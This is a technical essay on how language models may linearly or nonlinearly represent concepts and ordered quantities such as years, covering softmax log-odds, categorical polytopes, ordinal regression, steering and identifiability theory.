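The first of these matters a great deal. Without it, "W = 1" has no log-odds under softmax, as with a song's release year at the end of the title. And even when every token reveals its value, the theorem covers one pair at a time. The log-odds that the next word is female rather than male, over n pairs, are

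log Σⱼ exp(λ·γ(Yⱼ(1))) − log Σⱼ exp(λ·γ(Yⱼ(0))).

The overall log-odds are linear in the context vector if all pairs differ by the same vector, in both length and direction. The definition of γ_W requires only that the differences have the same direction, so a two-valued concept can satisfy it even if its overall log-odds are not linear.

The assumption of free variation is easier to drop, because the measurement theorem doesn't use it. The intervention theorem does, because many vectors have a positive inner product with γ_W and only the separable concepts narrow them down. To leave a single direction, Park and colleagues need d−1 separable concepts (4,095 in Llama 2 7B) whose directions, together with γ_W, span the whole space. In practice they avoid searching for these concepts by multiplying γ_W by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which gives λ_W under further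 assumptions. Free variation is plausible for some quantities, such as the year a text mentions, which can vary independently of the text's language. It is not plausible for a number's size and its number of digits, because the size determines how many digits there are.

The restriction to the last layer cannot be dropped. If F is everything the model does after some earlier hidden state h, the log-odds of two tokens are F(h)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). Since F is nonlinear, the direction in h that raises them fastest can change from text to text. Even the final normalisation matters, because it divides the hidden state by its spread. Just before that step, the log-odds are therefore a linear function of h divided by a number that also depends on h. This division changes the amount, which a regression probe has to read. If the step adds no constant, the division still preserves the sign, which is enough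 for a yes-or-no classification.

Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work, although probing and steering often work best there. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, nonlinear representations were most often in the last layer, where the theorems apply. This is almost the opposite of what the theory would suggest.

### Categories as corners

Theorists have already gone beyond two values to treat concepts with many unordered values. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, observe that "is an animal" has no natural counterfactual pair. They replace the contrast between two values with a feature that a token either has or lacks, and associate each feature with a set of tokens. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger".

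A vector represents a feature if adding it to the context vector makes the feature more likely and changes nothing else. It now also must not change the odds between words that have the feature. If adding the vector for "animal" favoured "dog" over "cat", it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog". By the softmax identity, the vector must therefore have the same inner product with both words' vectors. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, this inner product is a constant b > 0 for all tokens with the feature and zero for all others.

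Under this definition, a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog is. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy this only approximately, with tokens scattered around b and zero, but the scatter counts as error. The definition cannot represent a feature that comes in degrees. Treating a quantity this way would require a separate feature for each value, such as "is 1969" and "is 1970".

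The constant b gives each feature's vector a length, so the vectors can be subtracted. The vector for "bird" minus the vector for "mammal" represents the contrast mammal⇒bird. Park and colleagues represent a category with K values by the polytope whose corners are the vectors for those values.

According to a poster for the paper, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, the polytope is a simplex with K−1 dimensions when, roughly, contexts can produce any distribution over the K values. K probabilities that add up to 1 leave K−1 numbers free, and the context vector needs a separate direction for each. For three or more values, the condition rules out a straight line, because a single number would then set all the log-odds. The result does not settle whether an ordered quantity needs so much freedom.

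Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they estimated a vector in the language model Gemma 2B from 70% of the words and then projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored about 0.

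This is good evidence that many categories have a vector, but it only concerns membership in a category and doesn't show how the category's values are arranged. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticizes the work on polytopes for not considering how related features align with each other. For years or sizes, the main question is how the values align.

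### The objection from random concepts

The theory also predicts right angles between certain vectors. For example, because every mammal is an animal, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Park and colleagues found this pattern throughout WordNet. But random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that both the right angles and the polytopes are trivial consequences of high dimension, and that random data gives similar results. An earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, raised the same objection using a made-up hierarchy of emotions.

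Park, the categorical paper's first author, conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines and added several. In one, he paired each category with a random parent, and the right angles disappeared. In another, he shuffled the unembedding vectors, which amounts to replacing "mammal" and "animal" with random sets of words, one inside the other. The right angles remained, so overlap between the sets can produce them on its own. When he removed the overlap by estimating parent and child from separate halves of the data, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

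Lee and colleagues object to the random-parent baseline. If v and r are unrelated vectors of equal length, then v − r and r have a cosine of about −0.71 because r appears in both. The baseline was bound to fail, so its failure is no evidence for the theory. They also cite work showing that the rescaling used in these experiments can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular. However, neither point explains why the real vectors passed the split-data test when the shuffled ones failed it, which is the best evidence that the right angles reflect meaning.

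The polytopes have no comparable defence. Any K points in general position are the corners of a simplex if the space has at least K−1 dimensions, and these spaces have thousands. Park replies that the contribution was to define vectors with a length, from which polytopes follow naturally, and that tokens should cluster at the corners, though in practice they scatter a little. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but finding a simplex is still unsurprising. Finding that the vectors for a hundred different years lie on a line would be more informative, because random points in a high-dimensional space almost never line up, so high dimension could not explain the result.

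### Many values without a token for each

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop two of the premises at once. Their concepts can take any finite number of values, and the text need not reveal them. Several combinations of concepts can produce the same sentence, and a speaker's intention may leave no trace in it. In this model, hidden concepts generate both the context and the next token. The result is

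λ(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b,

where the bracket is a list with one entry for every possible combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. So the context vector is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts.

The approximation requires the differences between unembedding vectors to span the whole space, which is easy to satisfy. It also requires the context and the next token together to nearly determine the concepts. Finally, for the tokens that the proof uses, seeing one instead of another must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. This last condition is almost the reverse of Park and colleagues' premise that a single token reveals the value.

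Now take two contexts that differ in only one concept, with K values. Liu and colleagues show that the difference between their context vectors is approximately

λ(x₁) − λ(x₀) ≈ A_k·[log p(value | x₁) − log p(value | x₀)],

where A_k has one column for each value. The columns sum to zero, because the entries of A come from differences between probability distributions. With two values they are therefore a and −a, and the formula reduces to the vector a times the change in log-odds. This recovers the single direction of the binary theory. With K values, the columns can span up to K−1 dimensions.

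The evidence does not yet cover the new cases, concepts with three or more values. Every concept in the simulations was binary. For real models, including Llama 2 and Pythia, Liu and colleagues used the 27 binary contrasts from the earlier study because counterfactual pairs are hard to construct. As their theory predicts, the direction of each contrast matched the weights of a linear classifier for that contrast and not the weights for other contrasts.

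Neither extension can put the values in order, because both treat values as names. If 1869 and 1969 swapped names throughout, every premise and conclusion would still hold. The theorems therefore cannot imply that 1969 lies between 1968 and 1970, or that successive years are equally far apart. If years do lie in order on a line, that order must come from the probabilities the model learns for them.

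## What softmax log-odds require of an ordered quantity

If the order of the years has to come from a model's probabilities, those probabilities should also shape how the model represents the years. At the output, softmax makes this connection exact. Suppose a vocabulary has one token for each whole number from 0 to 100, and a context vector λ gives the next number a distribution centred on some value z. The log-odds of a number y against 0 are λ·(γ(y) − γ(0)). Together, these log-odds determine the number component of λ, which is the part that lies in the span of the differences γ(y) − γ(0). The rest of λ has no effect on the odds between numbers.

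The number component is a fixed linear function of the log-odds. As z rises in equal steps, the number component moves in equal steps along a straight line if and only if all the log-odds also change in equal steps. The shape of the code at the output therefore depends on the distribution the model predicts. The derivations below give this shape for a few simple distributions. They are original algebra from the softmax identity, except for steps credited to a source.

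### Number tokens on a straight line

The most direct way to extend the binary theory to numbers is to treat "one more" as the concept and 0⇒1, 1⇒2, 2⇒3 and so on as its word pairs. The definition that Park and colleagues give for two values then requires a single vector v such that, for every y,

γ(y+1) − γ(y) = α_y·v, with α_y > 0.

Adding up the steps gives γ(y) = γ(0) + p(y)·v, where p(y) increases with y. All the number tokens lie on one straight line, in order, though not necessarily evenly spaced. The score of each token is

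λ·γ(y) = λ·γ(0) + p(y)·(λ·v).

If λ·v is positive, the largest number has the highest score, and if it is negative, the smallest does. If it is zero, all numbers tie. A number in the middle is therefore never the single most probable one.

If the digits 0 to 9 were evenly spaced on a line, no context could give "5" more than about 10% of the probability that goes to digits, or "8" more than about 25%. But language models routinely complete "2 + 3 =" with "5", so their digit tokens can't lie on a straight line, and the binary definition fails when applied to every adjacent pair.

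Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved more generally, in *Stolen Probability*, that a word can never rank first if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors (the smallest convex shape that contains them all). Whichever way the context vector points, some other word's vector lies further in that direction and gets a higher score. For points on a line, the hull is the segment between the two ends, so no middle point can rank first, except in a tie when λ·v is zero.

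Demeter and colleagues also found the problem in practice, in small recurrent language models. In one model with vectors of only 50 entries, they took the 500 inside words that reached the highest probabilities anywhere in the training text. These words peaked at 0.004% on average, compared with 44.3% for the corresponding 500 outside words. A simple model based on counts of three-word sequences gave the same inside words an average peak of 20.7%, so they were predictable from the text.

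The problem mostly disappears in larger models. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. A token t can rank first if some context vector λ satisfies λ·(γ(i) − γ(t)) < 0 for every other token i, which linear programming can determine. They call a token that fails this test unargmaxable, and they found none in seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Thirteen of 143 translation models had some, mostly rare word fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports no unargmaxable words in two more transformer language models, using the same test.

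GPT-2's vocabulary includes many whole numbers as single tokens, and every one of them can rank first, so their vectors do not lie on a straight line. Grivas and colleagues did not discuss this consequence of the GPT-2 result. The result is weak evidence about what shape the vectors do form, because almost any arrangement in enough dimensions lets every token rank first. For 10,000 random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens once the vectors have more than about 30 entries. Even a very slight bend in a line of numbers would be enough for every number to rank first.

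Some output layers add a constant, called a bias, to each token's score, which can give a middle number the highest score even when the tokens lie on a straight line. Statisticians have long used models of this form for ordered outcomes. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) compares several of them for predicting disease severity. In softmax terms, its stereotype model places the tokens on a straight line and gives each one a bias. Its adjacent-category model with a common effect also spaces the tokens evenly.

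GPT-2 and Llama 2 have no biases in the output layer. However, a coordinate of the context vector can act as a bias if it stays constant across contexts, because it then adds a fixed amount to each token's score. This lets a model without biases predict a Gaussian.

### A Gaussian with a fixed spread

Suppose the model's distribution over number tokens is Gaussian, with centre z and spread (standard deviation) s:

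P(y) ∝ exp(−(y − z)² / 2s²).

Expanding the square gives three terms:

−(y − z)² / 2s² = (z/s²)·y + (1/s²)·(−y²/2) − z²/2s².

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is an inner product of two vectors with two entries each:

γ(y) = (y, −y²/2) and λ = (z/s², 1/s²).

If s is fixed, the second entry of λ is constant, and the first rises by 1/s² whenever z rises by 1. Equally spaced values of z therefore give context vectors equally spaced along a straight line, while the token vectors lie on a parabola.

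For example, take the tokens 40 and 60, with s = 10 and z = 55. The difference γ(60) − γ(40) is (20, −1000) and the context vector is (0.55, 0.01), so the log-odds of 60 against 40 are 11 − 10 = 1. The model considers 60 about 2.7 times as likely as 40. For any two numbers a < b, the log-odds of b against a are

(b − a)·(z − (a + b)/2) / s²,

which is linear in z and zero when z is halfway between them.

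Other vectors can produce the same probabilities, but the components that affect those probabilities must have the same general shape. All the log-odds are linear in z, so the number component of λ has to move along a straight line, in equal steps for equal changes in z. When the token vectors are projected onto the plane that these context vectors span, they have to lie on a parabola, up to a shift and an invertible linear map. Their components orthogonal to that plane can take any values, because they don't change the dot products with the context vectors.

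In the binary theory, each concept has one direction among the token vectors and another among the context vectors. With the Gaussian, only the context direction exists. The difference between the vectors for tokens a and b is a multiple of (1, −(a + b)/2), so its direction depends on the midpoint of the pair. The pairs 40⇒60 and 45⇒55 share a direction, but 40⇒41 and 41⇒42 do not. Adding (c, 0) to any context vector still raises the log-odds of every number against every smaller one by c times the gap between them. It also raises z by cs² and leaves the spread unchanged. So the context vectors have a straight-line code, linear readout and additive steering, even though the token vectors do not meet the definition from which the binary theory derives its probes.

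Under these assumptions, a straight code for the predicted value requires a curved arrangement of unembedding vectors. Researchers who look for a straight line among those vectors could therefore be looking in the wrong place.

### A spread that varies with the context

A real model is more certain in some contexts than in others. After "The Berlin Wall fell in", it should favour one year strongly, but after "The old house dates from", many years are plausible. The vectors for the Gaussian still work if s varies, but both entries of λ now change. The centre is

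z = λ₁ / λ₂,

the ratio of the two entries, and a ratio is not a linear function.

The size of the error depends on how much the spread varies. Suppose z ranges evenly over the numbers and s is 10 in half the contexts and 20 in the other half, regardless of z. The best linear regression on λ₁ and λ₂ then has an R² of about 0.74. Its estimate rises by 1.18 for each unit of z in the confident contexts (s = 10) but by only 0.29 in the uncertain ones (s = 20). If s is 10 or 11 instead, R² is 0.99. A regression probe can therefore do well either because the model represents z linearly or because the prompts all leave the model about equally certain. Plotting the probe's errors separately for confident and uncertain contexts would help distinguish these cases.

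The effect of steering would also depend on how certain the prediction is. Adding (0.1, 0) to the context vector raises the centre z by 0.1·s², which is 2.5 when s is 5 and 40 when s is 20, so the same vector moves the less certain prediction 16 times as far. Additive steering therefore fails to shift the centre by a constant amount, even though the vector still changes the log-odds of any two numbers by the same amount in every context.

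A model could also store z linearly in the part of the context vector that has no effect on the odds between number tokens. Softmax constrains only the component that affects these odds, so a regression probe given the full context vector could still recover z completely from information that has no effect on them.

The spread may also grow with the quantity, as when a model is always uncertain by about 10%. Setting s = z/10 gives λ = (100/z, 100/z²). These context vectors lie on a parabola, with those for large numbers crowded near the origin. If the distribution is instead Gaussian in ln y, with a fixed spread of 0.1, the same algebra applies with ln y in place of y, and the context vectors form a straight-line code for ln z. The two distributions are almost identical near their centres. They differ mainly in the probabilities they give to numbers far from z, and this difference is enough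 to make the context vectors form a parabola rather than a line.

### How the tails shape the code

In a Gaussian, probabilities fall extremely fast away from the centre. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at z and tails that fall more slowly. With a scale of 10, it is

P(y) ∝ exp(−|y − z| / 10).

The log-odds of 60 against 40 are then (|40 − z| − |60 − z|)/10. When z is below 40, moving it changes its distance from both numbers equally, so the log-odds stay at −2. They rise linearly as z goes from 40 to 60, and stay at +2 above 60.

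Real predictions probably have an even heavier tail, since text contains typing errors, changes of subject and other surprises. A simple model of this mixes the Gaussian with a small background probability. The table compares the log-odds of 60 against 40 under all three assumptions. The Gaussians have a spread of 10, and the mixture distributes 1% of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999.

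| Centre z | Gaussian | Laplace | Gaussian with 1% background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −2 | −2 | −2.0 |
| 55 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 6 | 2 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 120 | 14 | 2 | 0.0 |

Between 40 and 60, the three columns agree almost exactly. Outside that interval, the Gaussian log-odds keep rising and the Laplace log-odds are flat. The mixture log-odds rise and then return to zero, because 40 and 60 are both so unlikely that only the background remains. The difference between the vectors for 60 and 40 is a linear probe for z in all three cases, but for the Laplace and the mixture it works only within a bounded range.

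The Laplace distribution also produces a piecewise code. If z moves from 40 to 41, the log-odds of 41 against 40 rise from −0.1 to +0.1, and those of every other adjacent pair stay the same. If z then moves to 42, only the log-odds of 42 against 41 change. Each step from one whole number to the next therefore moves the number component in a new, independent direction. For the tokens 0 to 100, its path needs 100 dimensions, whereas the path for a Gaussian with a fixed spread needs one.

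Despite these corners, a linear probe can still read z perfectly. The log-odds of 100 against 0 are z/5 − 10 everywhere between 0 and 100, so the vector γ(100) − γ(0) gives an R² of 1. But if a researcher fits a probe only on contexts with z below 50, the training data do not vary in the directions that matter above 50. Nothing in the fit then gives those directions any weight, and an extrapolation test would show the probe's estimates no longer rising above 50.

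Softmax is therefore compatible with a straight line, a curve or a piecewise code for the same quantity. To predict which one a model uses at the output, a log-odds account needs an additional assumption about how probabilities fall off with distance. Researchers can check this assumption directly, because the model outputs a probability for every number token. They could plot the log-odds of two fixed numbers against the centre of the distribution and see where the line bends.

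### Thresholds such as "after 1950"

The binary theory cannot generally handle a quantity by treating it as a series of thresholds. Each threshold does define a binary concept, since a year is either after 1950 or not, and the token determines which. But each side of a threshold contains many tokens, so the log-odds that the year Y is after t are not generally linear in λ, just as the overall log-odds of female against male words are not.

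It would be convenient if a single direction worked for all thresholds. The condition for this is

log [P(Y > t) / P(Y ≤ t)] = β·λ − a_t,

with one vector β for every threshold and a constant a_t that rises with t. This is the proportional-odds model of ordinal regression, which Peter McCullagh described in 1980. If moving the context vector doubles the odds of "after 1900", it also doubles the odds of "after 1950" and "after 1990".

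If a model's log-odds are exactly linear for every threshold and over all context vectors, the vectors for different thresholds must have the same direction and length. Suppose "after 1950" had the vector β and "after 1960" had a different vector β′. Moving λ far enough in the direction β′ − β would make "after 1960" more probable than "after 1950", which is impossible. Edlinger and colleagues warn of the same contradiction in regression models that give each threshold separate effects. Over a bounded set of context vectors, the vectors for different thresholds can differ without contradiction.

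*Modelling Ordered Categorical Data* (Agresti, 1999) explains that cutting a continuous response into categories produces the proportional-odds model if the response's average is a linear function of the predictors and its noise follows a logistic distribution with constant variance. If the noise is Gaussian instead, the probit function (the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution) replaces the log-odds. The model still holds when categories are merged, so switching from years to decades would leave β unchanged. This is useful for language models because their vocabularies divide up numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

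But softmax is incompatible with proportional odds along any straight line of context vectors, unless the quantity has only two values. Along such a line, each token's score changes at a constant rate. The log-odds of exceeding the lowest value are linear only if the scores of all higher values change at the same rate, and the log-odds of reaching the highest value are linear only if the scores of all lower values change at the same rate. With three or more values, both conditions hold only if every score changes at the same rate, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A softmax model could satisfy proportional odds exactly only if its context vectors followed a curve.

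In practice the conflict may be small. With the fixed-spread Gaussian, every threshold probability depends only on z, so one direction ranks contexts correctly for all thresholds. When s is 10 and z is 0, 10, 20 and 30 above the threshold, the log-odds are about 0, 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. The steps grow, but a logistic probe would fit the first few quite well. The fixed-spread Gaussian is an adjacent-category model, and Agresti notes that adjacent-category and proportional-odds models usually fit well in similar situations.

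In simulations by Edlinger and colleagues, a multinomial model, which has the same form as softmax, gave only modestly biased probabilities when proportional odds generated the data. But proportional-odds models often gave poor estimates of data generated by a multinomial model, even with large samples. A shared direction for all thresholds is therefore a substantial assumption about a softmax model, and a good fit at one threshold isn't enough to support it.

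If the spread of the Gaussian varies, the thresholds separate in an informative way. "After t" is more likely than not when z > t. Since z = λ₁/λ₂ and λ₂ is positive, this is the same as

λ·(1, −t) > 0.

So each threshold has a perfect linear classifier, but its direction depends on t. For 1950 it is (1, −1950), which is also the direction of γ(1951) − γ(1949) and of γ(1960) − γ(1940). Logistic probes would succeed at every threshold, even though no linear regression on λ₁ and λ₂ could recover the year exactly. If probes for different thresholds, such as "after 1900" and "after 1950", had parallel directions, that would be evidence that one direction represents the year. A steady rotation between thresholds would suggest that certainty varies too.

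Proportional odds models also assume a hidden continuous variable, which the observed categories divide up. According to *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data* (2014), adjacent-category models have no such interpretation. In the fixed-spread Gaussian, z is the centre of a distribution over tokens, and the algebra does not require the language model to separately estimate an underlying continuous quantity.

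### Averaging two predictions

If a model encodes a quantity along a straight line, we might expect the point halfway between the representations of two contexts to represent the value halfway between theirs. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park et al.) shows that softmax has two natural definitions of "halfway", and they give very different results for a quantity.

They measure the distance between contexts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This leads them to give each distribution a second set of coordinates besides the context vector:

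φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ)·γ(y).

For each context vector, φ is the average unembedding vector, with each token weighted by its probability. Primal interpolation follows a straight line between two context vectors, while dual interpolation follows one between their averages φ.

At the primal midpoint, each token's score is the mean of its two original scores. Its probability is therefore proportional to the square root of the product of the two original probabilities, so a token that is very unlikely in either context gets little probability. Park and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. Halfway between a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", the model favours words that suit both, such as "the" and "called". Dual interpolation behaves like OR and keeps both cities likely. Park and colleagues write that it formally corresponds to a linear mixture of the two distributions.

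If we ignore the ends of the number range, two Gaussians centred at 300 and 700, each with a spread of 100, have context vectors (0.03, 0.0001) and (0.07, 0.0001). The average of these vectors is (0.05, 0.0001), so the primal midpoint is a Gaussian centred at 500 with a spread of 100. Both original contexts give the token 500 a probability of only about 0.05%, compared with 0.4% for their most likely numbers, but at the midpoint 500 becomes the most likely number. For unordered words, AND selects what two contexts have in common, but for numbers it can select an intermediate number that neither context predicted.

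An equal mixture of the two Gaussians also has a mean of 500, but it has peaks at 300 and 700 and a dip between them. Its variance is the variance within each Gaussian plus the variance between their centres:

100² + 200² = 50,000,

so its spread is about 224. This is the dual midpoint if the output layer can represent such a mixture. The two-entry vectors (y, −y²/2) can't, because every distribution they produce with a positive second context entry has a single peak. For them, φ contains only the averages of y and −y²/2. The dual midpoint matches the mixture on both and is a single wide Gaussian, with centre 500 and spread 224. A two-peaked midpoint therefore requires tokens that vary in more dimensions than the parabola.

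The primal midpoint represents confidence that the number is near 500, while the mixture represents uncertainty about whether it is near 300 or near 700. Researchers who average or interpolate vectors need to decide which they want. If the two contexts differ in certainty, the primal midpoint is closer in value to the more certain one, which has a larger weight. With spreads of 50 at 300 and 100 at 700, it is centred at 380 rather than 500.

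The same distinction affects steering. Park and colleagues recommend dual steering, which adds a probe's weights to φ instead of to λ. For a two-valued concept, they prove that this disturbs other concepts as little as possible if the model's distribution separates into the concept and everything else. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, it preserved unrelated probabilities better than ordinary steering. But for the fixed-spread Gaussian, the probe for z has weights proportional to (1, 0). Adding them to φ raises the average of y but leaves the average of y² unchanged, so the spread must shrink. If the centre starts at 300 and the spread at 100, the average of y² is 100,000, so the centre cannot pass √100,000 ≈ 316, where the spread reaches zero. In this example, ordinary steering adds (c, 0) to λ, which can move the centre any distance while keeping the spread at 100.

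## Theories that begin with a continuous hidden variable

Two lines of theory supply an assumption about how probabilities fall off with distance, which a log-odds account lacks. Both start from a continuous hidden variable, such as a date or a position, that shapes the data. One gives conditions under which a trained network recovers the variable up to a linear map. The other uses how often words occur near each other to predict that their vectors form a curve.

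### Recovering a hidden variable

Identifiability theory is the study of when training must recover the variables behind the data. Suppose a hidden vector z generates each observation x through an unknown function g, x = g(z). A network f takes only x as input. If f(g(z)) = Az for some fixed invertible matrix A, then f identifies z up to a linear map, and a linear probe could recover every coordinate of z exactly from the network's output.

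In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for contrastive learning, which trains a network on pairs of related observations, such as two altered copies of one photograph. For each observation x, the network f has to identify the partner x̃ among unrelated observations, using a softmax over the scores f(x)·f(x̃)/τ, where τ is a constant. Next-token prediction uses the same form, except that in contrastive learning the network computes both vectors instead of storing one of them.

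Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- The hidden vector z lies on the unit sphere, and all points of the sphere are equally likely.
- The partner's hidden vector z̃ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, p(z̃ | z) ∝ exp(κ z·z̃), which is a Gaussian confined to the sphere.
- The function g never sends two different hidden vectors to the same observation.
- The network is flexible enough to match the true distribution, and training reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited number of unrelated observations.

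The loss is then lowest when the softmax matches the true distribution of partners, which requires f(x)·f(x̃)/τ = κ z·z̃ for every pair. A map that preserves all inner products up to a constant factor can only rotate, reflect and rescale, so f recovers z up to those operations.

This argument relies heavily on the sphere. The squared distance between two points on it is 2 − 2z·z̃, so a Gaussian fall-off depends only on their inner product. For numbers on a line, the squared distance also includes the square of each number, which is why the number tokens lay on a parabola in the Gaussian example above. But the sphere also limits what the theorem shows about shape. If z has two coordinates, the sphere is a circle, and f maps it to another circle. Each coordinate has a linear readout, but the angle is not encoded along a straight line.

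A second theorem does produce a straight line. Here z can fill any convex body, such as an interval of years, as long as the score is a negative distance, −δ(f(x), f(x̃))/τ, and the partner's probability falls exponentially with the same kind of distance. The network then recovers z up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift. This result depends on the distance-based score, but language models score tokens with inner products, and under inner products an exponential fall-off led to the piecewise code of the Laplace example.

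Zimmermann and colleagues also ran simulations with ten hidden variables. A linear regression on the network's output recovered the variables with an R² of 0.994 when the assumptions held, and at least 0.98 in eleven variants that broke one or more assumptions. Recovery failed only when the hidden vectors were bunched more tightly than partners were, so that partners were no longer noticeably closer than other pairs. A linear regression also reaches 0.986 when a variable is laid out along a half circle, so scores in this range do not rule out some bending.

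### The same result for classifiers

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to ordinary classification, which is closer to next-token prediction because the network stores one vector per class. In the paper's model, each class c has a unit vector v_c, and the hidden vectors z of its members are scattered around v_c with density p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c·z). The classifier gives class c the score β w_c·f(x), where w_c is the stored vector for class c and f(x) is the network's representation of the input x.

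Log-odds are enough to see why the result holds. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of class c against class a, and softmax gives the classifier's:

true: κ z·(v_c − v_a)

classifier: β f(x)·(w_c − w_a)

At the lowest loss, the two are equal for every pair of classes. If the differences v_c − v_a span the whole space, which requires at least d + 1 classes in d dimensions, these equations make z and f(x) linear functions of each other.

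This is a log-odds account of a continuous variable, and it does not require the classes to come in opposite pairs or any class to differ from another in only one respect. The assumed scatter makes the true log-odds linear in z, much as a Gaussian with a fixed spread did for numbers.

The simulations suggest that the type of scatter matters. With five hidden dimensions and 100 classes, R² was 0.998 under the assumed distribution and 0.996 under a normal distribution, but only 0.854 under a Laplace distribution. This fits the earlier derivation, in which Laplace tails keep the code from being straight. In the contrastive simulations, however, R² stayed above 0.99 even with Laplace scatter. Recovery could also be poor when every assumption held. R² was 0.82 with 20 hidden dimensions, and 0.66 with five dimensions and very compact classes.

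Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to name the category of the object in an image and probed them for other properties. On one set of computer-generated scenes, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.21 for a probe on the raw pixels and 0.99 for a probe on the network. On a set of real images, the correlations for the object's two position coordinates were 0.83 and 0.71. A network can therefore linearly encode quantities it was not trained to report, as language models seem to do with the release years of songs. The researchers left out periodic variables such as orientation, because a network may represent these along a curve, and they did not test language models.

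### Models that make the same predictions

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) study next-token prediction without making assumptions about hidden variables. They ask how similar two language models' vectors must be if the models give the same next-token probabilities for every text.

The diversity condition requires both the context vectors and the differences between unembedding vectors to span the whole space. Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues showed that, under this condition, two equivalent models of the same dimension are related by an invertible matrix M, with λ(x) = M λ′(x) for every text x. Marconato and colleagues drop the condition and allow different dimensions. The linear relation then holds only for the components of the vectors that affect the scores, and the other components can differ arbitrarily between the two models.

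Invertible linear maps preserve straight lines and curves. So if one model has a straight-line code for the year in the components that affect its scores, every model with the same predictions has one too, and the same is true of a curved code. The predicted distribution therefore determines whether the code is straight or curved, which agrees with the derivations for the number component above. But a regression probe might instead read a component that has no effect on the scores, and the theorem gives no reason to expect another model to share that component.

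The paper's title refers to a further result about a text s, such as a song title, and a query q, such as "What year was it released?". A model has relational linearity for q if the relevant part of the context vector after s and q together is a linear function of the context vector after s alone, plus a constant. In that case, a multinomial logistic probe on the context vector of s gives exactly the model's relative probabilities for the possible answers to q. Either all models with the same predictions have relational linearity for q or none do, under conditions that again consider only the components that affect the scores.

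This could help explain how a probe recovers a year from a song title, even when the text after the title need not mention a year. With relational linearity, the log-odds of the year tokens after the question are linear in the model's vector for the text before the question. The year itself is then also linear in that vector if the model's distribution over years is, for example, a Gaussian of fixed spread. The theorem shows that if one model has relational linearity, equivalent models do too, but it does not show that any model has it.

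### How far text meets the assumptions

Text does not meet the conditions of the first two theories, because no function from a continuous z to texts can be injective. A text is a finite string of symbols, and there are too few such strings to give each point of a continuum its own. Liu and colleagues object to earlier continuous models of language on similar grounds and use discrete concepts instead. Years can avoid this counting problem because there are finitely many of them, but the text would still have to determine the year, which a text such as "The old house dates from" does not do.

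The theories' assumptions about distributions also fit language models poorly. Both theories use a single κ, which makes every context equally informative about z, whereas a real model's uncertainty varies greatly between dates. The classification theorem also assumes that classes are equally common, but word frequencies vary widely. The contrastive simulations suggest that moderate violations do little harm, but every simulation changed only the distributions and kept g invertible.

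Marconato and colleagues make weaker assumptions, but they still require two models to match exactly, which trained models never do. They give two reasons why even unlimited training might not fix this. The dimension of the vectors limits which distributions a model can express, and softmax gives every possible text some probability, although many strings never occur in real text. The identifiability theorems therefore show how a linear code for a continuous quantity could arise, but they do not predict that language models have one.

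### From co-occurrence to word vectors

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from statistics that anyone can count in a body of text. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is

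PMI(i, j) = log [P_ij / (P_i·P_j)].

If "July" and "August" each make up 0.1% of the words in a text, we would expect them to form one in a million of the nearby word pairs by chance. If they form four in a million, their PMI is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A PMI of zero means that two words appear near each other as often as expected by chance.

PMI is closely related to log-odds. For any three words,

PMI(i, j) − PMI(i, k) = log [P(j | i) / P(k | i)] − log [P(j) / P(k)],

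so a difference in PMI is the amount by which seeing word i nearby shifts the log-odds of j against k.

The link to vectors comes from word2vec, the 2013 method behind the "king" and "queen" result, which gives each word one fixed vector. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that its training objective is best satisfied when the inner products of the vectors equal the PMI, if the vectors have enough dimensions. Karkada and colleagues work with a close relative of PMI that stays between −2 and 2:

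M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / [½·(P_ij + P_i·P_j)].

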